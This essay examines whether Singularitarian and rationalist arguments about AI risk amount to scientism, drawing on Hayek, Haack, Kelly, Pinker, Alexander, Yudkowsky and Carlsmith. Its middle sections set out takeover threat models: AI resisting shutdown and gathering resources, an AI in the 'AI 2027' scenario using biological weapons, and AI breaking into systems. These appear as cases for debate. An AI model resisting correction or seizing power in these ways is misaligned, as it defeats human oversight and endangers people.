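# The charge of scientism against Singularitarianism and rationalist arguments about AI risk

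## What scientism means and who is accused of it

Scientism is exaggerated trust in science or its methods, and in its extreme form it is the belief that they are the only route to knowledge. Critics accuse two groups of it, though not always by that name: people who expect self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) to carry technology beyond human control or prediction, and people who fear that such an AI would destroy humanity. The critics say both groups trust computation to explain the mind, trust one method and its numbers to settle questions about the future, and hold the resulting beliefs much as others hold a religion.

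### Copying science and overrating it

According to the philosopher Susan Haack's *Six Signs of Scientism* (2012), "scientism" was a neutral word in the mid-nineteenth century, meaning the habits and manner of speaking of a man of science. It became pejorative early in the twentieth century, when enthusiasts promised that the methods of the physical sciences would transform the study of human behaviour.

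The economist Friedrich Hayek made the hostile sense current in English with *Scientism and the Study of Society*, an essay published in parts in the journal *Economica* from 1942 to 1944. He defined scientism as the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science", and his target was social science that copied physics. When he reprinted the essay in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), he stressed that he had no quarrel with natural science in its own field, but objected to people who claim to know how to investigate a subject before they have looked at it. He considered that habit unscientific, and said so again in his 1974 Nobel lecture.

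Hayek's argument rested on how physics had advanced. Physicists stopped explaining events by the purposes of some mind behind them and stopped classifying things by how they look and feel. Several different substances are white powders without taste or smell, for example, and only testing how they behave can distinguish them. But people do have purposes and act on how things appear to them, so a social scientist who copies physicists discards his own evidence. Hayek added that imitators often copy what scientists believe their methods are, which may differ from the methods they actually use. He also distinguished scientism from the closely related "engineering type of mind".

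Tom Sorell's *Scientism* (1991) uses the word for the conviction that the sciences, especially the natural sciences, are "much the most valuable part of human learning". One of his examples is Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who wrote in the 1960s that science alone could solve the problems of hunger, poverty and superstition. Hayek's criticism and Sorell's may well apply to different people. An economist who borrows equations from mechanics could still consider history more valuable than science, and a politician could value science above everything else without ever using an equation.

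Lugg and McDonald (1993), in *Critical Notice*, a review of Sorell's book, pointed out a gap in his definition. Valuing science highly is not a fault in itself, so a critic has to show that someone values it *too* highly, and the reviewers thought Sorell had mostly assumed this. Mizrahi (2017), in *What's so bad about Scientism?*, made a similar complaint about philosophers who use the word to answer scientists, such as Stephen Hawking, who call philosophy useless. If scientism is a mistake by definition, anyone who applies the label assumes the point in dispute.

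Haack accepts that the word, as people now use it, condemns by definition. The real work, she argues, is to say when deference to science goes too far, and she offers six signs:

1. Using "science" as a term of praise. Universities offer degrees in "Mortuary Science", while physics departments feel no need to stress that physics is a science.
2. Borrowing the trappings of science for show. One writer on crime proposed a law by which a criminal act equals a person's criminal tendencies plus his situation, divided by his resistance: C = (T + S)/R.
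3. Preoccupation with demarcation, the drawing of a line between science and what only pretends to be science. The philosopher Karl Popper drew it at falsifiability (whether an observation could show a claim to be false), put the theory of evolution on the wrong side, and later changed his mind.
4. Preoccupation with "the scientific method". Philosophers have proposed induction, conjecture and refutation, and Bayesian rules of probability, and have never agreed on one.
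5. Asking science to answer questions beyond its scope. An article in *The Lancet* on who should receive scarce medical treatment cited surveys of what most people think right as evidence of what is right.
6. Belittling other kinds of inquiry, or art. A lawyer shows this sign if he assumes that statistical studies of the law are worth more in themselves than the interpretation of it.

Haack does not count borrowing a tool that works as a sign of scientism. She has no objection, for example, to historians' use of a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to compare the ink in early printed Bibles. She also warns that people who defend religious knowledge, or the independence of ethics, sometimes think it enough to call their critics "scientistic" without engaging with their arguments. She advises critics to name the specific fault, such as a claim too vague to explain anything, mathematics that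 is only decorative, or speculation stated as confidently as an established result. A reader can check a forecast about AI for these faults.

### Strong and weak scientism

Strong scientism is the view that only scientific knowledge is real knowledge, while weak scientism is the view that it is the best knowledge but not the only kind. *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) adds a second distinction, between a narrow sense of "science" that covers only the natural sciences and a broad one that includes at least some of the social sciences and humanities. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who holds that the methods of science are the only reliable way to know anything and that physics is the whole truth about reality, has a narrow and strong view. W. V. Quine, who counted history and philosophy among the sciences, had a broad and strong one. The chemist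 Peter Atkins, who calls science the best procedure yet found for reaching fundamental truths, has a narrow and weak one.

Critics say that the strong form of scientism refutes itself. It holds that accepting a claim is rational only if scientific research justifies the claim. No research has justified strong scientism, so by its own standard, accepting it is irrational. The philosopher Rik Peels argues that no research could justify it, because neither an experiment nor a mathematical proof could establish it. Another argument concerns the senses and memory, which every scientist relies on but which are not products of science. Rejecting them as sources of knowledge would undermine science, but accepting them means that science is not the only source.

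Hietanen and colleagues think that three of their four varieties of scientism survive both arguments. Weak scientism avoids the first because it grants that common sense can yield some knowledge, so its defenders can use common sense to argue that science is superior. For the strong form, they propose treating scientism as a hypothesis and testing it by comparing the record of scientific methods with that of the alternatives, using criteria that different people can apply with the same result. As for the senses, scientists repeatedly check them and correct for their errors, so the results can be more reliable than the senses themselves.

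The reply works, but it weakens strong scientism. Hietanen and colleagues concede that the view can be no more than a working hypothesis until someone has gathered the evidence against other ways of knowing, and Rosenberg claims much more for it than that. They also name him as the only well-known clear supporter of the narrow, strong view that critics usually attack. The self-refutation argument therefore applies to few people, and it doesn't apply to anyone who merely thinks that science, or probability theory, is the best guide to the future of AI. Some critics also reject the weak form. In *No Matter How You Put It, Scientism Is Still A Bad Idea* (Blog of the APA, 2020), the biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls it an "epistemic disease" to regard science as either the only or the best source of knowledge. But a critic of the weak form has to show where another source of knowledge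 does better than science.

### The case against the label

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the word "scientism" was a way to avoid argument. When religious critics used it against his 2006 book *Breaking the Spell*, he called it an all-purpose smear for any scientific theory they disliked. The psychologist Steven Pinker counted four denunciations of scientism in two years in *The New Republic* alone. In *Science Is Not Your Enemy* (2013), he adopted the label for the beliefs that the world is intelligible and that knowledge of it is hard to get. He wrote that scientism "in this good sense" does not imply that current hypotheses are true, that only physical things exist, or that scientists should take over the humanities.

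The biologist Jerry Coyne welcomed Pinker's essay in *Pinker debones the "scientism" canard* (2013), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, and complained that people who make the accusation give no examples of scientism. The physicist Sean Carroll wanted to drop the word altogether, in *Let's Stop Using the Word "Scientism"*, on his blog Preposterous Universe. The biologist Austin Hughes replied to Pinker in *Scientism and the Integrity of the Humanities*, in The New Atlantis, that he had defended science, which none of these critics had attacked as such, and had not addressed scientism itself.

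Hughes is largely right about that. Hayek and Haack could both sign Pinker's two articles without taking back a word. Yet Pinker's essay also contains a condition that cuts against some of science's admirers: a movement that calls itself scientific, but does nothing to encourage attempts to falsify its own beliefs, is not a scientific movement. (Haack would say that openness to contrary evidence marks the honest inquirer in any field, historians included.)

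Dennett also granted, in *Dennett on Wieseltier V. Pinker in The New Republic*, that many scientists who take up the big questions are "often overconfident" and have little sense of what philosophers have already worked out. The piece was his contribution to a quarrel between Pinker and Wieseltier, the magazine's literary editor. He proposed joining forces with these scientists and teaching them, and saw no merit in declaring the questions off limits. He also held that nobody should write about consciousness or free will without knowing the relevant sciences.

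### Singularitarians and rationalists

None of these definitions was written with AI in mind. Critics of AI forecasts accuse two overlapping groups of scientism.

Singularitarianism is the belief that a technological singularity is likely and that people should act now to make it go well. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth, usually driven by self-improving AI, escapes human control or prediction. The best-known believer is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power, set the date at 2045, and predicted that people would merge with their machines and overcome most of the limits of biology, including death. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, published a statement of Singularitarian principles and helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial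 Intelligence. At that time he wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible.

He still thought the technology would be powerful, but within a few years he had come to believe that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would be deadly unless its builders first solved the problem of giving it the right goals. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working on that problem. The community that formed around his essays and the site LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is known as the rationalists and is unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members prize Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a claim according to how much better it predicts the evidence than rival claims do. Not all members expect a catastrophe, and many people who do are outside the community.

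The argument for alarm, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), comes down to four steps:

1. Engineers can build a superintelligence, and may do so fairly soon.
2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine the intended goals reliably.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off or altering it.
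4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore probably act against human interests, and people would be unable to stop it.

Kurzweil's hope and Yudkowsky's alarm both rest on the first step. They diverge at the second, where Kurzweil expects people to keep pace with their machines by merging with them. A critic who could show that no computer will ever think would therefore refute both. Showing only that the third step is weak would remove a reason for fear but leave Kurzweil's forecast unaffected.

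A charge of this kind against AI is much older than either group. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's own sentences into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that the public had come to treat scientific knowledge as certain, and that other ways of understanding had lost their standing as a result. This is close to what Sorell later meant by scientism, though Weizenbaum's phrase, which he used in a chapter title, was "the imperialism of instrumental reason".

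Weizenbaum's targets included colleagues who described a human being as an information-processing system. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that one could not tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum replied that a judge also has to choose, and answers for the choice as someone who has lived a human life. He thought people should keep some tasks for themselves, including a judge's and a therapist's, even if a computer could be made to perform them.

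## Whether intelligence is computation and computation is enough

Weizenbaum's objection was a moral one. Most later critics make a more factual complaint, that people who expect superintelligence trust computation to do things it cannot do. They often run three claims together:

- Minds are computations. This is the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation and so could run on a machine.
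- A person could survive as software, if a computer ran a copy of the pattern in that person's brain.
- Enough intelligence can solve almost any problem.

Survival as software makes sense only if minds are computations, but someone can believe they are and still think an upload would be a mere copy. The claim about solving problems doesn't depend on whether minds are computations or whether an upload would be the same person.

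### Minds as computations

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked a set of such beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". He wrote that its followers believe that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience either does not exist or does not matter. Lanier thought cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, had given science a great metaphor, but he objected to treating it as the only one.

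Lanier also had practical objections. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. Lanier pointed out that a machine could also pass because people had lowered their standards. He added that software had not kept pace with hardware, and that nobody had shown any ability to write a program clever enough to design its own successors. Much of his point about software is now out of date. Engineers have since trained neural networks on enormous quantities of text, and the networks gained new abilities as they grew, without anyone writing those abilities by hand. His point about subjective experience still holds, because no test of what a program can do shows whether it feels anything.

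Several critics of the AI forecasts accept that minds are computations. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation, the physicist David Deutsch says that he is a computer program but not an algorithm, since an algorithm has to halt once it has computed what its designer intended. Pinker agrees and says he had meant a mechanism or a computer program. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, lists the premises that Bostrom's argument needs, starting with the observation that thinking minds exist.

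Reviewing Bostrom's book in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols. It has no beliefs or desires, so it could not intend to kill anyone. The usual reply is that the danger lies in what a machine does. A chess program has no wish to win, in Searle's sense, but it still beats its opponent. The physicist Max Tegmark has remarked that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would be reassured by the claim that machines cannot have goals.

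This reply seems right, and it also answers much of Lanier's essay. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions that divide believers in transformative AI from sceptics, and they consider the disagreement philosophical rather than technical. But the argument for alarm depends only on a machine being able to plan and act capably. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. Even if she is right, a machine could still outmanoeuvre people in some other way.

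### Survival as software

Kurzweil promises that people will outlive their bodies, so his argument requires more than computers that behave capably. As Fisher and Severini note, he calls his position "patternism", the view that a self is the pattern that persists as the matter composing it changes. On this view, a computer that ran the pattern would be running the person.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues against the idea that a person could survive as software in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012). Suppose a computer scans Anna's brain and runs two copies of it. If each copy is Anna, then the copies are the same person, because two things identical to a third are identical to one another. But one copy can be bored while the other is enjoying itself, so they are not the same person. A defender could allow only one copy at a time, but Proudfoot answers that if a back-up would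 be a mere copy when a second one exists, it is still a mere copy without the second.

One possible reply draws on Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity shapes this debate. He held that identity is not what matters, and that dying while a psychological continuation of oneself lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. This is much less than Kurzweil promises. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), thought a person more likely to survive uploading if engineers replaced the brain gradually, so that there was no moment when one person stopped and another began. Gradual replacement helps with continuity, but someone could still make two copies of the finished upload.

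Proudfoot's argument seriously weakens the hope of software immortality, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's warning about AI. A machine that seeks resources is just as dangerous whether or not a person can be uploaded to it.

### Kelly's five heresies

Everyone in the dispute has a stake in the claim that enough intelligence can solve almost any problem. Kurzweil relies on it for his cures, and Yudkowsky for his expectation that people could not stop a hostile superintelligence. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, attacked it in an article there. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, listed five assumptions for which he found no evidence, and set against each a "heresy" that he thought had more:

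| Assumption | Heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Engineers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials |
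| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly points out that a squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He thinks minds are bundles of such abilities, each with its own scale, and that engineers always have to trade one off against another. He accepts the theory of universal computation, according to which any sufficiently capable computer can carry out any computation given unlimited memory and time. But he argues that real machines have neither, so only something very like brain tissue could think very like a human in real time. This objection concerns speed and resources, so it doesn't rule out a silicon mind that thinks in some quite different way, and Kelly expects many of those.

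His argument about limits is weaker. He asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum level of intelligence. But the human brain is limited by skull size and the energy a body can spare, and neither constrains a data centre.

### Whether there is such a thing as "smarter"

Pinker, who had embraced the label of scientism, takes Kelly's side on this. In 2022 he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, except for *g*, the statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves. Definitions of artificial general intelligence seemed to him either mystical or circular, since "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" undefined.

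In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and instead gave written arguments for his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. He accuses the alarmists of treating intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolating it from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

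Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human level. He also cites a 2022 argument with Pinker, who guessed that larger models would keep failing at sums such as two trophies plus one. GPT-4 managed this easily, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

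Alexander cites studies that find something like *g* among rats, among primates, and across animal species. He sees it in AI too, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for either.

Pinker returned to the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a spoof in Rand's voice, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" It takes half a point off Pinker's score for the length of his piece.

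Alexander has the stronger argument about the forecasts, and his examples count against Kelly's view that "smarter" means nothing. Horsepower may not explain how a car moves, but it helps predict which car will win a race, and forecasting who would prevail in a conflict requires only a similarly predictive measure. But no comparison between generations of GPT answers Pinker's remark about observation and experiment.

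### Three frames of a falling apple

Kelly calls the mistake "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He says no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Some experiments also cannot be sped up, because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism.

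Critics most often cite a passage from Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) as an example of thinkism. In a world where Einsteins are common, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The pattern stops after about four million bits, and humanity has ten years to study it before the next instalment. Over the decades, people reconstruct the physics of the world that sent it. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the slow-witted senders represent its makers. Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

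He hedges this by saying that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", perhaps ranked behind Newton's mechanics. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and needs infinite computing power. He would like to say that no real mind will come close to that ideal, but he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence.

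What could three frames decide? For two theories A and B, the rule for Bayesian updating is

P(A | frames) / P(B | frames) = P(A) / P(B) × P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)

The last fraction contains all the evidence. Three frames give three positions, and therefore one value for the apple's acceleration. That value is strong evidence against any theory on which unsupported apples stay where they are, but showing that the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. The three frames also can't distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. At thirty frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres from rest by the third frame. Over that distance the two theories' predictions differ by less than the width of an atom, while a pixel covers something like a millimetre. The last fraction is therefore effectively 1, so the odds between the two theories don't change.

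A computational physicist who writes as titotal goes further and doubts that the frames would favour even Newton's law of gravity. Two apples in view fall side by side and do not visibly attract each other. The pull between them is so slight that a breath of wind would hide it. Simpler explanations are available: the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory only by building an apparatus for the purpose, with a heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The evidence for Einstein over Newton came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the sun. (The pictures of an apple and grass that titotal asks readers to study are computer graphics, and the code behind them contains neither theory.)

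Yudkowsky's hedges make his claim easier to defend but weaker. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame, so if "consideration" means only that, the apple is irrelevant. If it means that the apple makes general relativity stand out from other theories, three frames are not enough, because they equally support every theory that predicts the same fall. Seeing two very different objects fall together would help somewhat more, since Einstein's theory explains why everything falls at the same rate, while Newton's assumes it.

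The story as a whole is more careful than its most famous sentence. After the first instalment, the humans cannot tell whether the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space or the workings of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by fixed rules. They fail to settle the question in ten years of brilliant thought, then settle it almost at once when the second instalment arrives. Later they read the aliens' scientific papers, send orders to alien laboratories and trick an alien into mixing some vials.

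An AI could run experiments in the same way, through robots or people it pays. Kelly himself has no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and that Pinker quotes as an example of doom, the AI covers the prairies with factories before it uses biological weapons. Some kinds of power also don't require new physics. A commenter on *against intelligence*, a LessWrong post, grants that superintelligence is not omnipotence, but adds that an AI with an internet connection could break into any system by finding unknown flaws in software. So Kelly's argument counts mainly against claims about speed. Speed still matters, because if an AI has to wait months for results, people have months to notice what it is doing.

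### Knowledge that no single mind has

Hayek had a different reason to doubt what one great intelligence could do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued that central planning fails mainly because the planner lacks facts, not because the calculation is too hard. A single mind with all the relevant facts could work out the best use of resources by logic, but no mind ever has them. They are scattered in incomplete and often contradictory pieces among many people, such as the shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Prices let people use what others know without learning it. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

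The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's reply to him on AI "does not consider Hayek", without saying which of Hayek's arguments he meant. Hayek's 1945 argument does seem to limit a superintelligent planner somewhat. Better logic does not supply missing facts, and some of those facts do not exist until people have to choose at real prices. An AI could gather far more facts than a planning ministry could, through sensors and the questions people ask it. It could also place copies of itself in every port, but it would then be running a network of local minds, each with a partial view, and might well need something like prices to coordinate them.

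This is a weak reply to the argument for alarm, though. Hayek argued that a planner will use resources worse than a market would. A government can plan its economy badly and still build nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did, and a hostile AI could buy what it needs at market prices.

### What AI did in 2026

If Kelly is right, AI should do best where thinking alone can finish the job, and mathematics is the clearest case. It doesn't depend on slow biological experiments, and a computer can check a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Even so, *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that an OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of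 them, most with a single prompt. That is an astonishing result for mathematics, but fewer than one in ten is still short of being able to solve almost any problem.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. This challenges Kelly's claim that no general mind can match specialised tools. But only about 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), and nobody could tell which ones until a laboratory had made and tested them. That success rate is useful to a laboratory that can test many candidates, but someone has to do the testing. This may be part of why Nautilus'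 *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, finds more for scientists to do than ever.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. Robbins's "Smarter at what?" is a fair question about such a score. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. More laboratory time would not correct these faults. A superintelligence would by definition have better judgement, but it would still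 have to wait for cells to grow in its experiments.

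## Whether one method and its numbers can answer every question

No experiment can yet show what a superintelligence would do, so forecasters have to reason without one. Rationalists think there is a right way to do this, whatever the subject. It is Bayesian updating, the rule behind the example of the falling apple, and in general terms it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

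Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. Both hear that an AI has deceived its operators, and they agree that this news is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if one isn't. The first person should move from 50% to 67%, and the second from 1% to about 2%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they still disagree about as much as before. If the news had been 10,000 times as likely, both would have ended up above 99%. Experiments sometimes produce evidence that strong, but there is none about what a superintelligence would do.

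The dispute is over how much Bayes' theorem can do, not whether it is true. It compares only claims that somebody has already thought of, and it requires a prior probability for each. When the evidence is weak, most of the disagreement comes from these priors, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### Yudkowsky's choice between science and Bayes

Yudkowsky ranks this rule above science as scientists practise it, and argues for this in *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* (2008) with an example from quantum mechanics. The equations describe a particle as being in several states at once, yet anyone who measures it finds only one. The traditional account adds that the other states vanish on measurement. The many-worlds interpretation drops this addition, so every outcome happens, each in a branch of the universe that people in the other branches can't see.

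Both accounts seem to predict the same experimental results, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the choice between them depends on the prior. Yudkowsky sets the prior by simplicity. He says that if both theories were written as computer programs, many-worlds would take fewer lines. He thinks physicists who reject it are following the rules of science, which require a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test. In his view, those rules give the wrong answer here, and he wants to break his readers' "allegiance to Science".

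In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky calls Bayesian reasoning stricter than science and writes that perfect Bayesians would not need a social process of science at all. It would therefore be wrong to accuse him of treating science as the only route to knowledge. Haack's fourth sign of scientism, preoccupation with a single method, fits him much better.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people are perfect Bayesians. He explains that scientists let only experiments decide because people who sat in armchairs trying to be wise had drifted into fantasy. His example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesian reasoners with similar priors cannot agree to disagree. Aumann, an Orthodox Jew, helped test whether the Torah contains hidden prophecies, and concluded that the project had not confirmed any. Yudkowsky would not want Aumann to think that probability theory made the test unnecessary.

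Pigliucci read this essay and two others for his blog, Rationally Speaking (2010). He was sceptical of the promised argument that Bayesianism is opposed to scientific practice. The contrast is odd, since many scientists routinely use Bayesian statistics.

Yudkowsky's own caveat is a stronger objection. He chose physics because its issues can be clear-cut. In healthcare or economics, he says, it may be impossible to state formally which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports. The future of AI is far more like economics than like quantum mechanics, and nobody can write "AI will destroy humanity" and its denial as two programs and compare their lengths. A rationalist who picks a prior for that claim is using judgement, which may be good, but Bayes' theorem doesn't make it any more authoritative.

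### Philosophy as a "diseased discipline"

Haack's sixth sign is belittling other kinds of inquiry, and some rationalists have been rude about philosophy in particular. Luke Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* on LessWrong in 2011, the year he became head of Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser complains that philosophers rely on intuitions without asking how the brain produces them, and that they keep reinterpreting dead authors. He advises anyone with a cutting-edge problem to look almost anywhere else before philosophy, and says they will learn more from mathematics and science even when the problem seems philosophical. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, addressed to the host of a philosophy podcast, he jokingly guesses that 99% of philosophy is rubbish, compared with 88% of physics, but he is serious about ranking philosophy lower.

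In the same essay, Muehlhauser also says that many important problems are fundamentally philosophical and that philosophy is unavoidable. He praises Bostrom and Dennett, and notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl based his work on causation partly on that of philosophers. He wants rationalists to use the standard terms and cite the relevant literature. So, much like the lawyer in Haack's example, he takes the questions seriously but belittles most of the people who work on them.

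A professional philosopher replied in the comments that it was healthy for LessWrong's members to ignore most of the profession, but that philosophers might want to learn from them. The philosopher had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading specialists, and those who answered had clearly missed the main idea. Neglecting a discipline therefore has a practical drawback, because the people best placed to find the mistakes in a theory can't follow it.

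### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that no method can predict the course of history. He reasoned that what people know strongly affects what happens, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, since anyone who could would already have discovered it.

Deutsch, who follows Popper, extends the argument to probabilities. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he observes that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not think either one unlikely. A forecaster needs some idea of the alternatives to give odds on an outcome, and future knowledge will add alternatives that nobody can list today. The chance that engineers will learn to control a superintelligence depends on ideas that do not exist yet, so on Deutsch's view any percentage for it is guesswork.

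This is a good objection to forecasting how someone will solve a problem, but a weaker one to forecasting whether someone will. In 2022 people could bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without knowing how it would do so. They only had to be able to recognise the outcome when it happened. Popper and Deutsch do give a reason to expect such bets to go badly, and we can test that expectation against the track record.

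### Hayek on what can be measured

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that physicists can usually measure the factors that matter in their theories, but that people who imitate them in other fields tend to judge what is important by what they can measure.

Hayek's example was unemployment. The leading economists of the day explained it by a lack of total spending, and they had good statistics linking the two. Hayek blamed distorted prices and wages, which left workers in industries whose products too few people wanted. He had no figures for this, because nobody knows what the undistorted prices would have been. There could therefore be better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than for a true one. Many economists still think Hayek was wrong about unemployment, but his point about evidence doesn't depend on his being right about it.

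Hayek thought that in such fields people can often make only a pattern prediction, a forecast of the general character of an outcome without its particulars. To predict the score of a ball game between players of about equal skill, an observer would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles from moment to moment. Someone who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make, and that forecast could turn out to be wrong. Hayek accepted the use of mathematics in these fields, because an equation can describe a pattern even when nobody knows which numbers to put into it, but he objected to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

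Hayek was also worried about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to argue that, if existing growth trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a century and population and industry would probably then collapse. Hayek complained that the media gave the report enormous publicity as a pronouncement in the name of science but kept silent about the devastating criticism it had received from competent experts.

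Like AI forecasts, *The Limits to Growth* combined exponential trends with a computer model and ended in catastrophe. The resemblance is a good reason to look for expert criticism of the AI forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. *The Limits to Growth* denied that its graphs were exact predictions, so in Hayek's terms it was also describing a pattern. People can use the prestige of science to promote a vague forecast as easily as a precise one.

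### How a 5% chance of catastrophe comes about

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk that by 2070 AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show the results of changing every probability by ten percentage points, with the last premise capped at 100%.

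| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI agents capable of gaining power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of these seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
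| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 1.6%** | **about 13%** |

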